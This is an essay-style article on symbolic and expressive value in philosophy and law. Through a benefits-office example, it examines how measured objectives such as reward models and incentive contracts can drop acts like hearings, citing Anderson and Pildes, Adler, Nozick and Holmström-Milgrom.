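# Symbolic and expressive value, and how optimizing systems can lose it

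## What symbolic and expressive value mean

Symbolic value and expressive value are terms from moral and legal philosophy for two kinds of worth that an act can have apart from its results. An act has symbolic value because it stands for something, such as a commitment or a bond. It has expressive value because it conveys or embodies an attitude, such as respect, concern or condemnation. Funerals, apologies and court hearings are examples. Philosophers disagree about how much weight such worth should have relative to lives, money and correct decisions, and some doubt that it should have any. The dispute matters in practice because offices and computer programs make many decisions by pursuing a measured target. If the target measures only results, an act that doesn't change them adds nothing to the score.

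Suppose Marta and Owen apply for the same housing benefit. Both have savings above the legal limit, which allows no exceptions, so the benefits office refuses them both. Marta gets an automatic letter stating the rule and the figure. Owen gets the same letter on the same day, but first an official reads his file, listens for twenty minutes while he explains that the savings are for his mother's care, and tells him in person that the answer is no. Both refusals are correct, and both applicants have the same right of appeal.

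An act's outcome value is the worth of its results, such as money paid, lives saved or correct decisions. The two refusals have equal outcome value, or Owen's has slightly less because it took up his afternoon. Yet Owen seems to have received something Marta did not. By listening, the official treated his account as worth hearing, which may have expressive value. The hearing may also have symbolic value if it stands for something larger than one official's attitude, namely that the state answers to the people it governs and that Owen is one of them.

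The two often occur together, but each can occur without the other. The coat of arms on Marta's letter stands for the authority of the state but expresses no particular attitude toward her. An official who winces at Owen's bank statement expresses sympathy without symbolizing anything. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Understanding Symbolic Value* (2015), a blog post on an article by the philosopher Andrew Sneddon, explains why. A symbol needs an interpreter and some ground for the interpretation, such as resemblance, convention or causal history, but nobody has to be trying to communicate. Owen could take the hearing as a sign of his citizenship even if the office had introduced it only to reduce phone calls. Another applicant could see the same desk and questions as an interrogation. When a symbol has several reasonable interpretations, it gives weaker support to a claim that depends on one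 of them.

Expression depends more on the attitude behind the conduct. When that attitude is bad, the person on the receiving end suffers what Anderson and Pildes (2000), in *Expressive Theories of Law*, call an expressive harm. Someone suffers this harm when neighbours toss bottles onto their lawn, but not when the wind blows the same bottles there.

A ritual is a repeated, formal act, not another kind of value, and its prescribed form is part of its point. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, uses the anthropologist Roy Rappaport's definition of rituals as "more or less invariant sequences of formal acts and utterances" that the performers did not wholly devise. *The Psychology of Rituals*, by the psychologists Hobson, Schroeder, Risen and colleagues (2018), adds that some elements of a ritual "lack direct instrumental purpose", in a passage quoted in Orbiter's *What's Up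 with Rituals?*. Owen's twenty minutes of talk were not a ritual because they had no prescribed form. An oath before he spoke, or a set form of words for announcing the decision, would have been a ritual.

Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, drew similar distinctions in asking why people want to choose things for themselves. The value of ordering for oneself from a menu is mostly practical, because diners tend to know what they like. If Scanlon wanted only an anniversary present that pleased his wife, he would do better to let her pick it, but he wants to choose it himself so that it reflects his feelings and his thought about the occasion. He calls this "demonstrative" value, which is close to expressive value. He uses "symbolic" value more narrowly than usual, for the value of having a choice when lacking it would mark a person as incompetent. For example, a diner may order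 badly for himself because he does not want to admit in public how little he knows about food. Intropi (2025), in *The Symbolic Value of Freedom*, uses a broader notion, in which having a freedom can stand for equality or for the status of a citizen.

However, an impersonal procedure sometimes has the better meaning, so the definitions don't favour the human official. In one of Scanlon's cases, a friend and a stranger are up for the same job. He might prefer that the result not depend on him at all, so that nobody can read it as his verdict on their merits or as a trade between merit and loyalty.

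Adams (1997), in *Symbolic Value*, argues that an act can have value even if it changes no results. A large part of virtue, he says, is being for good things and against bad ones, and symbolic acts are a way of being for or against something. His main example is from June 1940, when a loudspeaker in a German café announced the surrender of France and the customers jumped up and sang. The theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, an opponent of the Nazis, gave the Hitler salute and whispered to his friend to do the same, because there would be better things to run risks for. Adams does not condemn him, but thinks that refusing would have been admirable, although it would probably have achieved nothing, and he expects most readers to agree.

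That is an appeal to intuition, and there is little else in the argument to persuade a reader who does not share it. Adams also limits the claim. Refusing the salute would have been irresponsible if a conspiracy sure to bring down the regime had depended on giving it. A symbolic act loses its point when it does too much harm to the thing it is meant to honour. If Owen's hearing delayed ten urgent claims, an office that cared about claimants would have a reason to skip it.

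### What expressive value is not

A hearing usually has other benefits, any of which could explain a preference for Owen's treatment. The most obvious is accuracy, since an official who listens may learn that the savings really belong to Owen's sister. The example stipulates that this doesn't happen, but real cases seldom rule it out.

The chance to correct errors is a separate matter because it concerns what happens after a wrong decision. If Marta had no way to appeal, she would have a serious complaint, but an appeal form would resolve it without anyone needing to sit down with her.

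The hearing may also make Owen more trusting, and more willing to comply with the next decision that goes against him. Those are still results, even if they come months later, and an office that counts results can count them too. If the hearing has expressive value, it was worth something even if Owen left just as resentful as Marta.

Expressive value is hardest to distinguish from a mere liking for the familiar. People who grew up with counters and clerks may miss them simply because they were used to them. Expression also depends on custom, since a handshake conveys respect only among people who know what it means. Adams replies that convention determines the form, but not the worth of expressing the right attitude. One rough test, then, is to offer someone who misses the counter a new form that carries the same attitude, such as a phone call from someone who has plainly read the file.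 The call should at least partly satisfy him if he wanted respect, but not if he just wanted the counter back.

### Optimizing systems and the loss of an act

An optimizing system is a rule, an organisation or a program that chooses whatever scores highest on a stated objective. A benefits office is one if its managers reward it for clearing the most claims per week. The managers probably want something vaguer, such as decent treatment of claimants at a bearable cost, but they can't measure that, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in, as the objective.

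A reward model is a proxy that developers use to train AI systems. People judge samples of a system's output, often by picking the better of two answers. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments and score new outputs, and then train the first system to produce outputs that score highly. If the judges saw only finished text, the reward model has learned what people prefer to read. That leaves open whether it has learned anything about the act behind the text, such as whether anyone listened.

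Suppose a proxy rewards correct decisions and subtracts for staff time. Owen's hearing takes twenty minutes and adds nothing to the score, so the letter scores higher however small the penalty per minute. The problem is what the objective contains, not optimizing itself. An office could give hearings a score of their own, and the philosopher Robert Nozick's "symbolic utility" is a proposal to include that kind of value in the theory of rational choice.

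The office can lose the hearing in several ways. It can cut the hearing to save money, in which case everyone can see that the counter has closed. It can keep the hearing as an empty form, perhaps because a regulation requires one, with an official who has already decided and types while Owen talks. Or it can replace the interview with an imitation, such as a line in the standard letter saying that the office has carefully considered the applicant's circumstances when nobody has. A plain automatic letter like Marta's isn't an imitation, because it doesn't pretend that anyone listened.

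The empty form is the most puzzling of these, and the study of ritual helps explain it. OECS separates the fixed content of a ritual from what the performance shows about the performer. A churchgoer who mumbles the prayers through a scowl shows little commitment, but the words still carry the church's values because he did not write them and they do not depend on his mood. By the same reasoning, a hearing before a bored official may lose most of its expressive value but keep some symbolic value, as a sign that the state still considers itself obliged to hear people. According to the same entry, it is unclear how far a performance can decay before it stops counting as the ritual. Empty hearings are also harder to detect than a closed counter, which shows up in the budget, because their logs look exactly like those of real hearings.

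### The same-outcome comparison

We can look for expressive value by holding the result fixed and varying only how, or by whom, it is reached. Marta and Owen are an imaginary comparison of this kind, and *Carey v. Piphus* (1978) provides a real one from American law. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered what officials owed school pupils they had suspended without a proper hearing, if a hearing would have ended in suspension anyway. The Court ruled that the officials owed a nominal sum of no more than one dollar, unless a pupil could prove that the missing hearing had itself caused actual injury, such as distress.

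The Court refused to presume distress, for reasons that apply well beyond schools. A pupil may be upset about the suspension rather than the procedure. These pupils had denied the charges, and might have been just as upset if the school had disbelieved them after "a full-dress hearing". Some people do not know that a procedure was defective until a lawyer tells them. The one-dollar award is harder to interpret. The Court made it because the right to a hearing does not depend on the merits of the pupil's case, and because it matters to organised society that officials observe the right. So the law can recognise a wrong without a loss. But in the same opinion the Court described the purpose of due process as protection against mistaken or unjustified deprivations, which is outcome value, and one dollar is weak evidence of what the hearing was worth.

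If a study tells one group of people that a program refused Marta and another group that an official refused Owen, the first group may assume that the program is more likely to have made a mistake. Their answers would then measure beliefs about accuracy. A careful study tells both groups that the decision was correct, and keeps the reasons, the delay and the right of appeal the same.

Even if people prefer the hearing when everything else is equal, their preference does not show that the hearing is valuable, just as a taste for titles does not show that titles are valuable. Indifference does not show that nothing was lost either, since a person who never learns that nobody read his file will not object.

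*The real symbolic limit of markets*, a paper about objections to selling certain goods, starts from a challenge by sceptics to state the objection without relying on bad consequences or merely showing that people ought to change the meaning they attach to selling. In the case of the benefits office, a sceptic could say that if a letter seems cold only because people are used to hearings, they could get used to letters. The paper replies that some sales necessarily signal a choice between values that nobody ought to signal. It is much less obvious that an automatic refusal necessarily signals anything, and no survey of preferences could establish that it does.

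### Acts that demean

Some expressive acts are worth losing. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Anderson imagines a state that sends compensation cheques to people with little talent, along with a letter explaining that others do not value what they have to offer. The letter insults the recipients without changing how much money they get. Anderson's main target is the theory behind the cheques, that society should compensate people for undeserved bad luck. She argues that leaving out the letter would not rescue the theory, because aid given on the ground that someone is inferior expresses pity even if nobody says so. She also objects to making citizens display their inferiority to get help.

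Jonathan Wolff made a related complaint that a person who is out of work when jobs are plentiful has to convince officials that he is a failure before they will pay him. Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, replies that this shame rests on the belief that a person's worth depends on marketable talent, and that the citizens of an ideally equal society would not hold that belief. The reply may well succeed for that society, which is the only one Firth means to defend. But plenty of people in existing societies do measure themselves by whether anyone will hire them, and a program that checked their tax records and paid them without an interview would spare them a humiliation. If the official had spent those twenty minutes making Owen explain why no employer would have him, Marta would have been better off than Owen.

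## Whether the meaning of an official act counts apart from its effects

Owen's interview could honour or humiliate him, depending on the attitude behind it. An attitude is easy enough to attribute to one official, but harder to attribute to a benefits office, which has no feelings, or to a law that hundreds of legislators passed for different reasons. Anderson and Pildes argue that states do have attitudes, and that a state can wrong people by expressing the wrong one even if it does them no other harm. Their main critic, the law professor Matthew Adler, doubts that the meaning of an official act has any basic moral importance.

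### How a state can express an attitude

Anderson and Pildes define expressing a state of mind as showing it in words or conduct. Communicating it also requires intending that others recognise the message. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal but don't communicate it, because she doesn't want anyone to notice. An act can also express an attitude that didn't cause it. Cheerful musicians can play sad music, and legislators who feel no contempt for black citizens can still express contempt by taking away their vote to please white constituents.

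What someone treats as a reason shows their attitude. Suppose two men don't visit their mothers in the hospital, one because he has a contagious illness and the other because he finds hospitals unpleasant. Both do the same thing, but the second is callous because he treats unpleasantness, a perfectly good reason not to watch television, as a reason not to visit his mother. To evaluate a state's act in this way, we ask what the state accepted as a reason for treating people as it did.

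People can be wrong about what their acts express. In another of Anderson and Pildes's examples, a white hotel guest drops his car keys into the hands of a black man in a business suit, whom he mistakes for the valet. He means no offence but insults the man anyway. The target's reaction doesn't settle the meaning, since people differ in how easily they take offence. General agreement doesn't settle it either. Men in American offices used to compliment female colleagues on their looks, and few people saw anything wrong with it. Anderson and Pildes think it was insulting even then, because the men did not treat one another that way. An act's meaning depends on how it fits with a community's other practices, and the community must be able to recognise that meaning if it thinks hard enough.

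This lets the theory's supporters criticise a custom that everyone accepts, but it also makes their interpretations hard to check. If the agent, the target and the public can all be mistaken, it is not obvious what evidence would show that an interpretation is wrong.

To explain how groups have attitudes, Anderson and Pildes borrow from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Neighbours shovelling snow off the same street are clearing it together only once they have committed themselves to one another, so that anyone who wanders off owes the rest an explanation. Similarly, a group has an attitude if its members are jointly committed to expressing it as a body, even if none of them feels it privately. A block association whose members all dislike a certain neighbour can still be friendly to him and invite him to its parties, if they have agreed to keep personal dislikes out of the association's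 business. By the same reasoning, a benefits office could respect Owen even if the official who interviews him is sick of claimants.

An expressive harm therefore lies in the principle behind how someone treats a person, even if that person doesn't feel hurt or know about it. Anderson and Pildes compare it to adultery, in which the betrayal itself is the wrong, whether or not the spouse discovers it. On that view, a sham hearing would wrong Owen even if he went home satisfied. Silence can also be an expressive harm when the situation demands a response. This is how they explain nominal damages like those the Supreme Court approved for the suspended pupils, where awarding a dollar expresses recognition that the state did wrong.

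### The annexation of Richmond's suburbs

Anderson and Pildes think that much of American constitutional law already works this way, and one of their main examples is *City of Richmond v. United States* (1975). In 1970 the population of Richmond, Virginia, was 52 per cent black. The city then annexed surrounding land, which reduced the black share to 42 per cent. It also replaced citywide elections for its nine council members with elections by ward, and four of the nine wards had heavy black majorities. The Supreme Court held that this gave black voters power in proportion to their numbers, so the annexation had no discriminatory effect under the Voting Rights Act. But it still sent the case back to a lower court to determine the city's purpose, because annexing the land in order to discriminate would be unlawful whatever the effect.

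Anderson and Pildes regard this as one of the purest statements of the expressive view in American case law, because the purpose alone could make a legally harmless act unlawful. The example is weaker than they suggest. The Act itself prohibited changes with a discriminatory purpose, so the Court could apply the text without a theory of expression. Black residents also went from a majority of the city to a minority, a real change even though the Court found that it was not a discriminatory effect in law. And banning bad purposes is a sensible way to prevent bad effects, since officials who set out to weaken a group's vote will often succeed.

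Anderson and Pildes imagine a state that responds to a petrol shortage by letting some drivers fill up on certain days and the rest on other days. It could divide them by odd and even number plates or by race. Either way, everyone has the same chance to buy petrol, and the state doesn't label anyone inferior. Anderson and Pildes say that dividing drivers by race would still plainly be unconstitutional, because it would express a needlessly divisive conception of the public.

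A sceptic could reply that the scheme would be wrong because it would stir up hostility. Anderson and Pildes answer that courts do not investigate whether a particular law does so, and that school desegregation orders stirred up plenty of hostility without becoming unconstitutional. This shows that hostility is not the legal test, but it doesn't show that judges would want the same test if racial classifications had never harmed anyone.

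### Laws that change behaviour through their message

Some scholars who write about "expressive" law make a different claim, that a law can change what people do through its message as well as its penalties. Adler (2000) recounts in *Expressive Theories of Law: A Skeptical Overview* how the legal scholar Cass Sunstein moved from something like the moral claim to this causal one. Sunstein had suggested that a society might insist on an antidiscrimination law for expressive reasons without knowing whether the law helped anyone. By 1996, in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, he had backed away from the idea that such expression matters whatever its consequences. Some people object that emissions trading treats clean air as an ordinary good with a price, but Sunstein did not think this was a good objection if trading would save billions of dollars and protect the environment equally well. He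 still believed that officials should pay attention to a law's message, because it can shift social norms.

Richard McAdams, in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), also explains part of law's influence without relying on penalties. His two main mechanisms are coordination and information. A yield sign can work with no police officer present, because each driver knows what the others expect. When a town bans smoking in restaurants, smokers may learn that more of their neighbours object to smoke than they had realised.

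These mechanisms could all be real even if the moral claim were false. If the only point of Owen's interview were to increase acceptance, as research on procedural justice suggests it would, the office could replace it with a leaflet that worked as well.

### Adler's objection

In his overview, Adler denies that the linguistic meaning of an official's act, the kind of meaning that sentences have, is ever a basic reason why the act is right or wrong. A preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, will sometimes think that an official ought to say a particular thing, but only because saying it will satisfy preferences.

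Adler then asks whether a more sophisticated morality would be different. As Koppelman (2001) summarises the argument in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, Adler starts from simple utilitarianism, then considers theories that value other consequences, then duties and prohibitions, and then specifically political principles. He never has to add meaning as a separate factor. For example, he holds that an inferior legal status harms people only if it damages their self-respect, lowers their social standing or cuts them off from other goods. He does allow judges to consider what a law expresses, because expression may be a good proxy for the damage they want to prevent.

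Anderson and Pildes reply that Adler has confused expression with communication. Suppose a judge tells a vicious criminal that his crime was horrific and that the state condemns him for it, then lets him go. If condemning him only required saying the words, this would be an inexpensive substitute for prison, but the public would conclude that the judge did not mean it. Words can even undermine the attitude they are meant to express. If a well-meaning state put up signs at public toilets to announce that Jews were welcome, a Jewish visitor might well sense unease instead.

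They also argue that Adler's method could not have revealed the moral relevance of expression. He went through the considerations that make an act right or wrong, such as welfare and desert, and found that almost none of them has communicative content. But on their view, expression concerns how we take such considerations into account. Concluding that expression doesn't matter because it isn't one of these considerations is like concluding that multiplication is irrelevant to mathematics because it isn't a kind of number.

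Adler, in *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, accepted the distinction but denied that it hurt his case, because he had meant to criticise only theories that depend on linguistic meaning. Anderson and Pildes defend a theory about attitudes, which people can express without linguistic meaning, as the shoplifter does. They had remarked that he was largely criticising a position they did not wish to defend, and he agreed: the two sides had "failed to join issue".

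Adler is right about the definitions. If Owen's interview has expressive value, that value comes from the official's listening and not from anything the official said, so an argument about linguistic meaning doesn't apply to it. But Adler did not endorse the broader theory either, so this doesn't show that the interview has expressive value. There is also still a disagreement over whether it is bad for a state to treat people as inferior when doing so has no bad effects.

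### Why expression should matter at all

In a passage that Koppelman quotes, the law professor Deborah Hellman, who herself defends an expressive approach to equal protection, calls Anderson and Pildes's article "largely explanatory rather than justificatory". The article describes how states express attitudes and how courts respond, but she finds no explanation of why expression should matter in its own right.

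The complaint is mostly fair, but Anderson and Pildes have one argument that doesn't depend on what courts do. They say that if humiliating people were wrong only because of the psychological damage, a state would be free to humiliate anyone thick-skinned enough not to be harmed.

Koppelman develops this thought with the story of King Rex, who stamps "BLACK" or "JEW" on the papers of some subjects, fines them for walking in the parks and proclaims them inferior. Everyone else considers him an idiot. A private fund repays the fines and compensates the victims for legal costs and any distress. Nobody loses money, friends or self-esteem. Koppelman thinks the victims still have a complaint, because people need and deserve recognition, an idea he traces to Rousseau and Hegel.

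In his real example, which is milder, tourists who had strayed into the Supreme Court justices' private lift mistook Justice Thurgood Marshall for the operator. Marshall played along and enjoyed telling the story afterwards. He seems to have suffered no distress, but the tourists still had good reason to be embarrassed.

Many readers will share these intuitions, but Koppelman concedes that his point about Marshall could be treated as a minor amendment to Adler's view, which would add recognition to the list of good consequences. He thinks the political complaint about second-class citizenship goes further. His cases also differ from Marta's. Rex singled out certain subjects and declared them inferior, whereas Marta got a plain letter that applied the same limit to her as to everyone else. A right not to be insulted would therefore not be enough to give her a right to have someone listen.

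In *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, Blackburn (2001) suspects that we don't need the idea of expressive harm. Speed limits exist to prevent injuries, but a police officer doesn't have to prove that a speeding driver endangered anyone. Similarly, the ordinary harms that contempt tends to cause could justify a rule that officials must respect citizens as equals, and a court could enforce that rule even when no harm occurred. This would explain the Richmond decision without any special kind of harm. Blackburn leaves open whether the ultimate reason for equal respect is its consequences or something else.

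Strudler (2001), in *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law*, objects that a judge who reasons like this could uphold a racial segregation law. The judge would have to consider seriously whether permitting segregation would have the best consequences, and Strudler thinks that merely considering this expresses contempt for the victims. This argument against Blackburn is close to circular, because the dispute is about whether contempt is bad apart from what it tends to cause. But it does show a drawback of a purely consequentialist version of Blackburn's proposal. King Rex's subjects would have a complaint only because kings who behave like Rex usually do damage, which is probably not how they would put it.

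### Hurd's doubts about punishment

A prison sentence seems to condemn the offender as well as confine them, so punishment looks like a promising case for the expressive view. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued that fines and community service condemn too weakly, and that the state should shame offenders where prison is too expensive. In *Expressing Doubts About Expressivism*, Hurd (2005) criticises the idea that a punishment is justified because it contradicts the message of the crime.

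Hurd points out that most criminals are not trying to send a message. It is also hard to supply one for them. For example, it is unclear what a drunk driver expresses by swinging recklessly around a blind curve and hitting nobody, or how that differs from what a tax evader expresses. Hurd kept falling back on "disrespect for the victim". But if rape and petty theft both mean only that, an expressive theory gives no reason to punish them differently.

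Her moral objection begins by supposing that condemning crime is good in itself. The state would then have some reason to punish people more than they deserve, if doing so condemned the crime more effectively. It would also have a reason to fake punishments, such as by putting on a convincing show of punishing a brutal rapist and then quietly giving him a new identity in a faraway place, as long as nobody found out.

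The objection about messages is weaker against hearings than against criminal sentences. Listening to Owen in his interview only has to express some respect, and nobody has to work out exactly what it expresses or set a matching penalty.

Anderson and Pildes can answer the objection about fakes because they don't treat expression as a goal. They compare expressive principles to the rules of grammar, which govern how we speak but don't tell us to produce as many correct sentences as possible. A state that faked its punishments would not be condemning anyone, because it would not be acting on the reasons that condemnation requires.

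The same answer raises a problem for an obvious way to repair an optimizing office, which is to give hearings their own score. Anderson and Pildes deny that we can add expressive and material harms on one scale. If the office interviews Owen only because interviews earn points, the points are its reason for listening to him. Rewarded hearings can still have worth, since officials can want their office to do well and also care what a claimant tells them. But the score would record only that an interview took place, not the office's reason for holding it.

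### Decisions made by a program

All of these writers had legislatures, courts and other human institutions in mind, so applying their arguments to Marta's automatic letter is an inference they did not draw.

The letter has linguistic meaning. Hurd imagines a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random and happens to produce a good novel. The novel means something because it follows the conventions of English, although no one wrote it. Likewise, Marta's letter means that she will not get the benefit, whether or not anyone composed it for her. Adler discusses this kind of meaning, but it doesn't follow that the letter expresses an attitude toward Marta. The program compared her savings with a limit, and a program that simple has no view of her.

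The office, by contrast, can have attitudes if Gilbert is right about groups, and it chose to use the program. Any expression would then lie in the choice to automate, which we can examine in the same way as the missed hospital visits. Two offices could send identical letters even though one automated so that people behind on their rent would get an answer within a day, and the other because its managers thought claimants were not worth an official's time.

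Such reasons are hard to tell apart from outside. Blackburn describes a three-member journal board that will publish a paper only if it is original, important and scholarly. Each member thinks a submission fails on a different criterion, so all three vote to reject it. The author may conclude that the board considers his topic unimportant, but two of the three members think it is important, and the same is true of the other criteria. Blackburn therefore proposes to attribute a purpose to a group only if nothing else credibly explains its conduct. Suppose a club refuses members who live south of the river, where the residents are black, and accepts only those from the north, where they are white. If the river has no bearing on what the club does, we can conclude that the motive was racial even if nobody mentioned race.

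By this test, Marta's letter alone is not enough to show that the office acted with contempt, because speed, cost and consistency are all credible reasons for sending it. A pattern of decisions could be stronger evidence. If the council interviewed every business owner who applied for a grant but sent every benefit claimant a form letter, even though both decisions depended on a single figure and the sums were similar, an innocent explanation would be harder to find.

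Neglect is easier to establish than a hostile purpose. Blackburn's example is the American immigration service of the time. Its failure to publish rules could be mere bungling, and its failure to make appointments could be due to a shortage of secretaries. But he thinks that together such failures showed disregard for green-card holders, even if nobody had decided to treat them badly. An office that automated its decisions could express the same disregard if it never asked whether the people it refused might need to be heard. But an office neglects someone only if it fails to give her something it owes her, so we need to know whether it owes her the attention of a human being.

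European data protection law partly supports the view that the meaning of an official act counts apart from its effects. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined possible justifications for such a right against the state, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and concluded that none supports a general right. He would usually prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

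Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), defend human judgment for reasons that would hold even if machines became more accurate. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be exposed to judgment, so that judge and judged could in principle change places. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members, unlike a program, may one day be defendants.

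This argument concerns the relation between the judge and the person judged, not a message between them, so Adler's objection to linguistic meaning does not apply. The argument could apply to Owen, whose interviewer might lose his own job and need the same benefit. But it is much stronger for jurors, who must weigh the evidence, than for an official applying a fixed savings limit. The legislators who set the limit and the managers who bought the program could also come to need the benefit. When the rule leaves nothing to judge, it is unclear what Marta gains from having it applied by someone who could end up in her position. The argument is stronger where an official has discretion, for example in deciding whether someone had a good excuse for missing a deadline.

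### If Adler is right, and if he is wrong

If Adler is right about linguistic meaning, the wording of Marta's letter matters only through its effects, with one exception. As Anderson and Pildes note, Adler's survey of moral considerations includes a prohibition on lying, which depends on what a speaker communicates. So it would still be wrong for the office to write that it had carefully considered her circumstances when nobody had. Owen's hearing could still have value of its own, because listening is not a statement in words. But it would have no such value if Adler is also right that inferior treatment harms people only through its consequences, and if the same holds for the good of respectful treatment. The hearing would then be worth only what it contributes to accuracy, trust and peace of mind. An office that measured those benefits properly could close the counter whenever the costs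 outweighed them, without losing anything else of value.

If Adler is wrong about consequences, people can have a valid complaint about official treatment that left them no worse off in any other way. For her own complaint to be valid, Marta would still need to show that her office's choice expressed disregard, or that the office owed her a hearing. Even then, her complaint might not outweigh the claims of other people who were waiting for an answer.

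## What happens when an objective leaves expressive value out

An office that has to weigh Owen's hearing against other people's waiting time needs some way to count both. Anderson and Pildes deny that one scale could do this. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, was more hopeful, and proposed a rule for rational choice with a separate term for what an act stands for:

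DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

DV(A) is the "decision value" of an act A, and a rational person chooses the act with the highest decision value. CEU is causal expected utility, EEU is evidential expected utility and SU is symbolic utility. The Ws are weights that set how much each of the three counts.

### Nozick's terms

We calculate an act's causal expected utility by multiplying how good each possible result would be by how likely the act is to bring it about, then adding up the products. This is roughly what people mean by weighing the consequences.

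Evidential expected utility weights each result by how likely it is given that the person does the act, whether or not the act causes it. It usually agrees with causal expected utility. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, retell one of Nozick's examples in which the two differ. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who didn't have it. The disease is genetically linked to a taste for academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but choosing athletics would be a sign that he isn't Stu's son. Evidential expected utility counts that good news in favour of athletics, while causal expected utility leaves it out because Joe's career can't change who his father is.

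Nozick once thought it absurd to give any weight to what an act indicates but doesn't cause. He changed his mind because of Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has set up two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. Causal reasoning favours taking both, since your choice can't change what is in them. Evidential reasoning favours taking one, since people who do so nearly always get the million. But few people who take both boxes would still do so if the smaller prize were $1, and few who take one would still do so if it were $900,000. Nozick concluded that people give both kinds of reasoning some weight, and that they are right to.

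Symbolic utility comes from what an act stands for. If an act symbolizes something good, it takes on some of that thing's value, even if it does nothing to bring that thing about. Nozick says this is ordinary utility that reaches the act through a symbolic connection instead of a causal one. One sign of symbolic utility is that people keep doing something despite strong evidence that it doesn't work. He suggests that minimum wage laws may symbolize helping the poor, and that some anti-drug measures may symbolize reducing drug use. A reformer who wants to end a harmful policy of this kind may have to offer another that symbolizes the same thing.

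He also considers a version closer to expressive value, in which the symbolic connection lets a person express an attitude, and the utility comes from expressing it. This version more easily explains why people don't perform symbolic acts all the time. Washing one's hands may always symbolize freedom from guilt, but the value of expressing that depends on how recently one last expressed it. Owen's second hearing in a week would probably be worth less to him than his first.

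Suppose that sending Owen a letter has an expected utility of 10, and that a hearing has 9 because it takes up staff time. Neither choice is evidence of anything beyond its effects, so the causal and evidential figures are the same. The hearing has a symbolic utility of 5 and the letter has none. If the causal, evidential and symbolic weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the hearing scores 8.2 and the letter 8. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the letter scores 9 and the hearing 8.6. The choice depends on the weights, and Nozick has no theory of what they should be, though he says he would welcome one.

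The rule is also limited because symbolic utility is utility for whoever is choosing, and Nozick concedes that nothing in the theory guarantees that the meanings are good. If an office's managers liked the symbolism of making claimants explain their failures, the rule would give a humiliating interview a high score. So the rule shows how a rational agent could take meaning into account, but not what an office owes Owen.

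### Whether expected utility already covers symbolic value

Many decision theorists would say that the third term is unnecessary, because an ordinary expected utility calculation can include anything a person cares about. Nozick's main reply concerns probability. In such a calculation, a one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal is worth a tenth as much as reaching it, but an act with that chance may not symbolize the goal at all. He also notes that a rise in inflation from 9 to 10 per cent causes more concern than a rise from 16 to 17, because double digits symbolize inflation out of control. Similarly, an office that heard a random tenth of its claimants would not be showing each claimant a tenth of the respect it would show by hearing them all.

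Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility*, defends the extra term by returning to Frank Ramsey's 1926 construction of expected utility. Ramsey wanted to use people's choices among bets to infer what they believe and how much they want things. To start, he needed an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin lands heads. Bets on other propositions would distort the measurement. For example, a football fan may refuse to bet against her own team at any odds because the bet would feel disloyal. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she was certain her team would win.

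Cooper argues that propositions that are not ethically neutral closely resemble symbolic utility. If so, a theorist has to recognise symbolic utility before there is a scale of expected utility to reduce it to. He concludes that decision value should replace expected utility as the central idea in rational choice theory. Expected utility would then be an approximation that is good enough when nothing symbolic is at stake.

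The argument shows that symbolic utility can't be ignored, but not that it is irreducible. Nozick himself says that we should measure utilities in situations without symbolic connections and then use the results elsewhere, much as we zero a kitchen scale while it is empty and can then weigh anything on it, including what we took off. His point about probability is the better reason for giving symbolic utility a separate term.

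A defender of expected utility can respond by describing the outcomes as "refused by letter" and "refused after a hearing", rather than as "refused" in both cases. The second outcome can then have a higher utility. In a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak (2009) lists questions that decision theory must answer whatever people use it for, including how finely to distinguish outcomes.

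One problem with redescription is that the theory may no longer rule anything out. Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea looks inconsistent, but the inconsistency disappears if "tea when I could have had coffee" and "tea when I could have had juice" are different outcomes. Redescription could make almost any set of choices consistent in this way, so a defender needs some limit on which descriptions are allowed.

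Nozick adds that what an act symbolizes can depend on the alternatives. Owen's hearing may stand for respect only because the office could have just sent a letter. If the description of an outcome has to include all the available options, the outcome's utility can't carry over to a decision with different options. There is also a regress. If officials start holding hearings to obtain the newly listed benefit, this new reason may change what the hearings are worth, and the outcome then needs yet another description.

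These problems are serious for a general theory but less so for a benefits office, which could add "heard in person" to its list of outcomes. But someone has to add it, and the office has to record it for each case. If the database stores only the decision, the amount and the date, Marta's and Owen's records are identical, even if a philosopher would describe their cases differently.

### Why an office stops doing what it doesn't score

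Leaving meetings out of the score can do harm because officials may stop holding them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991, using a model of an employer who can measure some parts of a job better than others.

With only one task, the model is simple, as *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025) sets it out. A worker puts in effort a, and the employer observes output y = a + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². The worker gets a fixed sum plus a share b of the output. If r is how much the worker dislikes risk and effort costs the worker (c/2)a², the best share is

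b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

When r and c are both 1, the employer should pass on half of the output if the variance is 1, but only a tenth if it is 9. The noisier the measure, the weaker the incentive should be. It is much harder to measure how attentively an official listened than how many claims she cleared, so this formula already suggests paying less for listening.

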